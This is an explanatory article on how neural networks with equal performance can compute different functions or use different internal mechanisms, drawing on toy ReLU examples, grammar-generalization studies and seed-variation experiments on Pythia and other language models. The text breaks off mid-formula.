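# How networks that perform equally well can work differently inside

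## What equal performance leaves open

Two neural networks can do a task equally well and still compute their answers in different ways. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this under several names, including the Rashomon effect, underspecification and non-identifiability. The general term is underdetermination, which means that more than one solution fits the data and the measure of success. It matters whenever someone infers how a system works from what it achieves, whether the system is a classifier of medical scans or an AI agent whose goals they want to predict.

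### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a function built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by an adjustable weight, adds the results together with an adjustable constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A network's mechanism is the steps by which it turns an input into an output.

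Training sets a network's weights using a list of examples, each an input with its desired output, and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones (for example, the sum of the squared errors). Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in small steps that lower the loss, going through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with the same program and data but different seeds produce different networks. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training. The test is in-distribution if those examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a source that differs in a stated way, such as photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set.

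The weights affect the training loss only through the outputs on the training inputs. Two settings of the weights with the same outputs there have the same loss, whatever they compute elsewhere and by whatever route. A rough count shows how much freedom this leaves. To fit d examples exactly is to satisfy d equations, and with n weights to satisfy them, n being larger than d, about n − d directions of movement remain free. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, turned the count into a theorem. For units with a smooth nonlinearity, and after at most a tiny adjustment of the data, the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, and such settings certainly exist if the last hidden layer has more units than there are examples. (ReLU has a corner at zero and falls outside the proof, though a version with the corner rounded off qualifies.)

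Cooper's count requires more weights than examples, but even with unlimited examples, networks that perform equally well can differ. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the order rule, so the training source never produces it, and the loss does not depend on how the model continues it. The trained model still balanced the counts on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an added signal that pushed them towards or away from the matching rule. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of balanced completions differed widely. The loss therefore does not explain the 43.7%,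 and the explanation has to lie in the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes the procedure prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### Different functions, different steps, different encodings

Underdetermination comes in three kinds, and a single toy task is enough to show them all. Suppose that a network has to return the absolute value |x| and that every training input lies between −1 and 1. Two networks with two hidden units each do this without error:

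A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x)

In A, one unit passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, so their sum is |x| for every number. In B, when x is between −1 and 0, the last term is zero and the rest comes to 1 − (x + 1) = −x. When x is positive, the last term adds 2x, so the total is −x + 2x = x. When x is below −1, however, both of B's hidden units output zero, leaving only the constant 1.

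| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A and B are different functions that agree on the training range, so no amount of data from that range would separate them. Infinitely many other networks also fit the data. For any constant c of at least 1, the network c − ReLU(x + c) + 2·ReLU(x) equals |x| from −c upwards and stays at c below that point. Raising c moves the weights along a line where the training loss is always zero, and every point on the line is a different function. The architecture does restrict the choice a little. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, the small-step procedure just described, become almost linear soon after an input leaves the training range. A and B are both straight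 lines to the left of −1, but A has slope −1 and B has slope 0.

Two procedures can also compute the same function on every possible input and take different steps. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, a program can run through them in a loop, or it can evaluate n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100 the loop passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 5,050, while the formula passes through 101 and 10,100 on the way to the same result. Comparing outputs will never tell the two apart. The toy task has its own case of this. Give B one more hidden unit:

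C(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x)

For every x, the first three terms now sum to −x and C, like A, equals |x|. But C computes −x and then adds 2x if x is positive, whereas A adds a positive part to a negative part. Switching off the unit ReLU(x) inside each network reveals the difference. With an input of 0.5, A then outputs 0 and C outputs −0.5.

The remaining difference is one of encoding, where two networks compute the same steps with their units ordered or their weights scaled differently. For example, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) is A with its hidden units swapped. In general, let W and b be the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer, V the weights that lead out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and the reordering in V undoes the one in W. A layer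 of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates about 10^3498 orderings for a network with three such layers. ReLU networks also allow rescaling, since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry for networks with a single hidden layer. Every ReLU network has these two symmetries, and some have others, according to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019).

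Reordering is a trivial difference for a study of mechanisms, but it can make two copies of the same network look unrelated when someone compares them weight by weight. Reordered copies must agree on every input, so two networks that disagree on any input differ by more than reordering. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, applied this check to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the networks from the same initial weights with several different algorithms. The resulting networks all misclassified roughly 11% of the validation images, but on average two of them gave different labels to about 8% of the images, so they computed different functions even on ordinary images. Real networks that perform equally well on average usually don't give the same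 output for every input.

Different steps are harder to distinguish from different encodings than the toy task suggests. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no precise criterion for "the same algorithm" exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version takes the remainder on division at each round, while Euclid's own repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. These could be two algorithms, or one algorithm at two levels of detail. The difference disappears on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide there is by repeated subtraction. A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same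 function, based on chains of transformations that preserve the function. A claim that two networks use different algorithms therefore means little until its author names the intermediate quantities being compared.

Reizinger and colleagues classify these differences another way. They use "functional non-identifiability" for a difference in function on inputs that have probability zero. They use "parameter non-identifiability" for any two sets of weights that compute the same function, so the term includes both different steps and different encodings. They also argue that weights matter even when the function is the same, because two networks that now give identical outputs may respond differently to further training.

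### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

The idea entered machine learning from statistics. Breiman (2001), in an essay on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, named it after *Rashomon*, the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. Breiman's simplest case is a linear regression that may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three possible equations, which had almost no variables in common, and asked which was better, since each implied that different variables matter. Breiman was criticizing a habit among statisticians of fitting a simple model, finding that it fits well, and then reading nature's workings off its coefficients. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam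 Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the objection that if many different models are equally good, nobody can determine which of them generated the data. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time, and it ended in 32 distinct minima with about the same test error.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reported that the problem had grown as models improved, although one might hope that a model would have to copy nature's inner workings to predict nature nearly perfectly. The problem grew because the gains in accuracy had come from ever larger families of models, and larger families contain more ways to predict well.

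D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The wider spread matters more here than the drop in average accuracy, because all 50 copies should have failed in the same way if the training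 data had simply been wrong for the job.

Some apparent differences between seeds come from the choice of test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in seed, and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02%. Within the training distribution, a "lucky" seed's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on which images happen to be in the test set. The networks still erred on different images (one was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs), but their overall quality was nearly identical. Jordan did find real differences between seeds under distribution shift, which agrees with the ImageNet result.

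*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds in the statistics for comparing medical-imaging models, and finds that stronger evidence is then needed to claim that one model outperforms another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. Seeds that gave high robustness on one test set also did so on another for networks that read handwritten digits, but the correlation between test sets was as low as 31.1% for networks trained on images of frost on Mars.

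All these experiments after Breiman's compare outputs. They show that equally good networks often compute different functions, and the results from the 50 ImageNet classifiers make it likely that the networks rely on different image features. To find out whether two networks also take different steps to reach their outputs, researchers have to examine their internal computations.

### Why this is a difficulty for selection theorems

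Some researchers hope to infer an agent's internal structure from its success. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) uses that name for results about which types of agent a selection process, such as evolution, machine-learning training or economic competition, will favour across a broad class of environments. An agent's "type signature" consists of the components that represent it (such as a goal or a world model), the inputs and outputs that connect them, and the way these abstract parts correspond to the underlying physical or computational system. A typical proof shows that any agent without a particular structure does worse than some rival, so we should expect selection to remove it. When several mechanisms perform equally well, such a proof does not show which of them selection will produce. A theorem that assumes only good performance can therefore establish only what all good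 performers have in common, which may be only their behaviour. Coherence theorems, Wentworth's leading example, show only that an agent acts as if it had a utility function and a probability distribution. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that any policy that performs well could have a counterpart that is just a lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and contains no goal, world model or planning. Such a table grows exponentially with time, so the post suggests ruling it out by limiting the length of a policy's description, which is an assumption beyond good performance.

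## Two grammar rules learned from the same sentences

Someone wrote the absolute-value networks A and B to agree on the training range. Ordinary training produces the same situation in a linguistics task, where a network has to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. English speakers do this by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb.

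| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The statement about the dogs is ambiguous, since both rules turn it into the same question. The statement about singing separates the rules, because the relative clause "who doesn't sing" comes before the main verb and has its own auxiliary. If every training question comes from an ambiguous statement, both rules fit the training questions perfectly. Researchers then give the network statements that separate the rules and check the first word of each question it produces. A network that follows the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, scores 100% on this test,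 and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing separating sentences. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested what networks without such a built-in rule would learn. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary of it, on a small artificial fragment of English. In some training examples the network had to turn a statement into a question, and in others it had to copy the statement unchanged. The copying examples could include separating statements without showing how to turn them into questions. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks for each architecture, each from different starting weights.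 In one architecture, most of the networks scored low on the separating statements, but one was almost perfect.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, found a similar spread in another architecture, where accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the seed. They also tested a second task, changing sentences from the past tense to the present. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that makes the verb agree with its subject writes "swims", and one that makes it agree with the most recent noun writes "swim". Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. When the training data distinguished between the two rules, ordinary networks learned whichever one the data supported, so their behavior on ambiguous data reflected inductive bias rather than ability.

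Later studies used transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes words through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which set how much information each word takes from the words before it. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) concluded that transformers learn the rule based on word order, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed such results largely to stopping training too early. On datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20% accuracy on separating sentences, average accuracy reached 80% when they kept training long after accuracy on ordinary test sentences had levelled off. They called this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", a late jump from memorizing to generalizing in small arithmetic tasks. Networks of intermediate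 depth made the change most often, while very shallow or very deep ones rarely did.

The training objective accounts for more of the disagreement. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives on five grammar tasks. Only language modelling, which counts errors in predicting every word of both the statement and the question, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. The earlier negative studies used an objective that counts errors only in the question. Even with language modelling, accuracy on separating questions averaged only about 75%, because some seeds reached 100% and others fell well short.

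### Fifty seeds and a measure of instability

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) set out to explain this variation between seeds in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, later published as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025). They trained six-layer transformers on question formation for 300,000 steps, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Every run reached 100% accuracy on new sentences of the training type. Accuracy on separating sentences varied widely between runs, and in many runs it rose and fell repeatedly during training.

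To measure these swings, they saved each network every 2,000 steps and computed the average change in accuracy from one saved copy to the next, a quantity called total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy on separating sentences at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6. Training for 300,000 steps gives 150 checkpoints, so a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. The measure is therefore high when accuracy swings repeatedly and close to zero when a run changes rule once, late in training.

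In this experiment, all the runs with low total variation ended at either 0% or 100%. The formula does not require this, since a run that stayed at 50% would also have a total variation of zero. Runs that swung more tended to end further from both extremes. On the original training data, accuracy in every run first dropped to 0%, which corresponds to the linear rule, at about the time the training loss stopped falling. Accuracy then began to rise, with large swings in many runs, and for some seeds the swings continued even as the training steps became smaller. Meanwhile, the training loss and the accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady, so the changes could not be detected from either. Qin and colleagues interpret the swings as competition between the two rules.

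### How the training data decides the outcome

The statements that the networks only had to copy determined which rule they learned. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn example. In a right-branching sentence, any extra clause comes at the end, like "that do wait". Qin and colleagues kept the training questions fixed at 50,000 and varied the mix of copied statements, which usually also numbered 50,000.

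| Copied statements | Result on separating questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong tendency to the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Markedly fewer hierarchical runs |
| 90% centre-embedded, 10% right-branching | Stable runs divide between 0% and 100% |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Linear rule, 0% |
| All right-branching | About 25%, neither rule |
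| None | No run learns the hierarchical rule |

Random guessing among the four auxiliaries would also give 25%. Networks trained without centre-embedded examples had never processed a statement with a clause inside its subject, which probably explains why they followed neither rule. One such statement in a hundred was enough for the networks to follow the linear rule consistently.

For the tense task, Qin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number fixed. No copying was needed, because a centre-embedded sentence stays ambiguous as long as the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. All seeds were perfect on ordinary test sentences. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching separating sentences (such as "my zebra behind the peacocks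 smiled") and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones. By the time the share reached 50%, most seeds succeeded on both.

Whether a run settled on any rule depended on how varied the sentences were. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct syntax trees, so sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words count once. They classed a run as committed to a rule if its final accuracy on separating questions was above 95% or below 5%. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded and had fewer than five distinct trees, training was stable but the networks did not commit. A network trained with a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, and guessed on very different ones. With 5 to 20 trees the runs were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The same three stages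 appeared in data that favoured the linear rule. Stable training alone does not show that a network has learned a general rule, because training is also stable when a network memorizes a few sentence patterns.

None of these mixtures contains a training question that contradicts either rule, so the data don't strictly determine the choice, even where nearly every run learns the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that distinguish the two rules to 100,000 training examples, and the networks then followed the hierarchical rule within a few thousand steps. Qin and colleagues made the outcome predictable without such questions by changing sentences unrelated to forming questions. Changing the objective or the number of layers can also change which rule a network learns from the same sentences. (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* covers the effect of model size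 on this task.) The outcome therefore depends on the data and the learner together, and nobody could predict it from the training questions alone.

A language model has to predict each word of a statement before it can copy it, which could explain why copied statements affect how it forms questions. In a right-branching sentence, the verb is close to its subject, so a model can predict the verb's form from the preceding words. Qin and colleagues argue that tracking the sentence's tree becomes more efficient when a centre-embedded clause of varying length separates the two. Ahuja and colleagues give a related explanation based on simplicity. They scored a hierarchical grammar and a linear one on how simple each was and how well it predicted the training sentences. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and failed to in a case where it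 scored lower. Qin and colleagues object that this does not explain why the linear rule comes first or why models trained from different seeds generalize differently. A preference for the simpler grammar could therefore be at most part of the explanation.

The clean division into two rules may be partly due to the tidy artificial grammar. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children and found that their behaviour varied considerably with the particular pair of auxiliaries in the sentence, which neither rule predicts.

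### Whether the two rules are two mechanisms

These experiments show that the networks compute two different functions. They also give evidence about mechanisms, because two networks that turn the same separating sentence into different questions must differ somewhere in their steps. That evidence doesn't extend to the ambiguous sentences, where the networks give the same answers and might also take the same steps.

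Some early evidence supports the objection. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a sentence's main auxiliary from a recurrent network's summary of the sentence. The classifiers worked well even for architectures whose networks mostly followed the linear rule. Those networks had the information that the hierarchical rule needs, and could have differed from hierarchical ones only in a late step that selects the auxiliary. However, the classifiers show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Murty and colleagues approximated the internal computations of transformers with trees. The trees came close to correct English syntax whether or not the transformer generalized hierarchically, although the computations were most tree-like in transformers of the depth that generalized best.

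Ahuja and colleagues found both rules inside the same network. They switched off attention heads without changing any weights, and searched for the heads that best produced a chosen behaviour. At 15,000 steps, one network scored 30% on separating questions. One subset of its heads, the hierarchical subnetwork, scored 100%. Another, the linear subnetwork, scored 0% but was still perfect on ordinary questions. Both subnetworks could still be found late in training, when the full network had moved towards the hierarchical rule. Two failures of the search are evidence that it does not simply create the behaviour it looks for. It failed on networks with random weights, and it found no linear subnetwork after training on data that included separating questions, even with 128 different search settings. The second failure is stronger evidence, because a trained network offers far more material to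 select from than a random one. The result suggests that two runs with opposite behaviour can contain much the same two mechanisms and differ in which one prevails. This does not hold for every architecture, because networks with one head per layer yielded neither subnetwork.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for internal differences on the ambiguous sentences among 79 question-formation transformers that differed essentially only in seed. In 59 of them, just before the question began, at least one head in the first three layers consistently directed a large share of its attention to the main auxiliary. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 networks mostly followed the hierarchical rule on separating sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The networks therefore differed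 internally even where their outputs agreed, and this difference helped predict which rule they followed. Yet replacing the attention pattern of these heads with a uniform or average one changed accuracy on separating sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads do not seem to carry out the rule, unless other parts of the network compensate for their loss. None of these studies traces the full sequence of steps from a statement to the chosen auxiliary.

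Li and colleagues studied 270 transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fit both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every closing bracket also has an earlier partner). Of the two- and three-layer networks with an attention head that tracked nesting violations, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules give different answers. These heads came in two main types, which were about equally strongly associated with following the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, networks with one type followed the nesting rule less often, while networks with the other type followed it more often. Attention had therefore helped the first group follow the rule and hindered the second. Networks that tend to follow the same rule can thus depend on different internal parts to do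 so.

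## Language models retrained from new seeds

The grammar networks were small and learned an artificial fragment of English, so larger models trained on ordinary text might be less sensitive to the seed. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and two models that matched the true probabilities perfectly would make identical predictions, whatever their seeds. Larger models come closer to a perfect match, which is a reason to expect their predictions to depend less on the seed. The evidence so far is that predictions on ordinary text do become more alike with size, but behaviour that the training data don't determine can vary more from seed to seed in a larger model than in a smaller one.

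### Predictions on ordinary text

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of openly available language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. The original developers trained each size once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing each of those sizes to ten seeds. Each new run used different starting weights and a different order of the data.

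Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and measured how far apart their predictions were. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the next token w after a context s, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ_w p(w|s) · log( p(w|s) / q(w|s) )

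The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(1.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.25), or about 0.33 bits. Averaging over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text gives the expected per-token divergence for each model size, at each stage of training.

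| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Context begins to matter, differently for each seed |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, roughly level in the smallest | Context matters more, including repeated sequences |

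The loss fell throughout training, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models' predictions got closer to the true probabilities while getting further from one another. This is possible because the models all started from the word frequencies and then improved in different ways. The last phase began at about the time induction heads form. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads stabilize training, but the only evidence is this coincidence in timing.

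Across seeds, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Results also varied widely between words, which the averages don't reflect. Models from different seeds converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. The largest models in the study had only 410M parameters. All the contexts came from the same source as the training text, so the late convergence doesn't show how the models would behave on inputs that never appear in that source.

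### How often anyone has trained a large model twice

Scores on standard tests vary little between seeds, but individual answers vary more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds reached about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If four options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. They also found two outlier runs in which the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. Both were models with 410M parameters, the largest size, but two runs are too few to show that instability grows with size.

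Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The standard deviation was 2.0 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. The spread between seeds was generally well below the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, the models averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing, so their similar scores there don't show how much scores would differ between seeds once some of the models could do the test.

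Two 2026 studies differ on how much language models vary between training runs. Both examined a short first stage of training on an artificial language before the main training on natural text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3B model without this stage averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a set of tests. However, their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of the extra stage on that test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly high variance between three runs of the same setup, both at 154M and in larger models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating a 1B run from its own seed gave models only slightly closer to the original than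 models from other seeds, so the seed isn't the only source of differences between runs.

Few large models have been trained more than once, because of the cost. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, uses one seed per configuration and cites other recent work that does the same because of cost. Van der Wal and colleagues listed three earlier collections of repeated runs: 25 copies of BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), ten GPT-2 models across two sizes below 400M, and the ten 7B models, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. *Signal and Noise* (2025) added ten 1B models. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

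### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

An average score over many questions can hide a skill that some training runs acquire and others don't. Such differences matter for the debate about emergence, the abrupt appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Some researchers think the ability becomes learnable at that size, while others think all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026): runs at a given size fall into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, and the proportion of runs in each changes gradually with size.

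To see how this produces a jump, suppose researchers train ten seeds at each of four sizes, and each run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%.

| Model size | Successful runs out of ten | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 72% | 90% |

The mean rises by 18 points from each size to the next, although no run scores near 18%, 36% or 54%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes, although only two more runs in ten succeed. Someone who trains one model per size may see a jump between any two neighbouring sizes, or even a fall. Reporting a standard deviation with the mean would not help much, because readers would assume that scores cluster around the mean, when none are near it.

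Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size from 200 seeds. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the share of successes rose gradually from there. The runs still fell into two clusters when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

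On a similar counting task, the unsuccessful cluster disappeared in the largest models, as one would expect if variation fades with size. But as the models became wider, the share of successful runs first fell and then recovered, even though the successful runs themselves kept improving. Single-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed at twice the maximum training length. Success on the training lengths therefore did not show whether a network had learned a procedure that works for longer sequences.

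Retraining a real language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of models from the openly available Qwen2.5 family with random ones. Then they trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each case below.

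| Model | MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5B | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5B | Above 20% | All runs around 25% or more |
| 1.5B | 10% | All runs around 25% or more |

A score near 0% is worse than guessing, and means that the model did not produce an answer in the required format. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a model had relearned the test format, and less in what it knew about the subjects. The 1.5B model also split into clusters when the share of MMLU questions was lower, so extra size changed the point at which seeds diverge but did not prevent it. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak rather than two clusters.

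This experiment is a weaker test than full retraining because all the runs inherited nearly all their layers from one pretrained model, which probably makes them more alike than independent runs would be. The 1.5B models were also trained on the data five times and the 0.5B models only twice, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

The question-formation task most clearly shows variation that grows with size. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds at each depth on data in which 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. On questions that separate the two rules, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, and some fell to 0%. If seven in ten had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, and comparing means would have shown no effect of depth. The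 deeper networks could learn a consistent rule, but the data still allowed either one. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some seeds learned the linear one.

### The same development in different heads

Similar outputs don't show that models trained from different seeds also work the same way internally. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several ways parts of two models can correspond, including what they do, where they are and when in training they appear. Trott tested location and timing for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every size. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes,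 with higher correlations between sizes for larger models. The layer in which the heads appeared was much less consistent.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same combination in a more specific skill, distinguishing the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's representations of such a word in two sentences predicted how related people judged its two meanings to be. In the standard release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 directed attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling the attention of these heads reduced performance more than disabling that of other heads in the same layer, so they contributed to the skill.

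Across the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M, performance changed sharply at similar points in training, and attention to the clarifying word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Heads, like hidden units, can swap places within a layer without affecting the output, but these swaps can't move a head to another layer. The networks might still carry out the same step one layer earlier or later. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the standard releases, so the evidence for the other seeds shows where heads attend but not what they contribute.

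These differences limit what researchers can learn from one model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating circuits found in a model trained on disease data as an explanation of the disease, unless the circuits reappear in models trained from several seeds.

A broader comparison found more in common. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a 3M-parameter transformer with two layers of eight heads. For each head and each token in its context, they computed a susceptibility:

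χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

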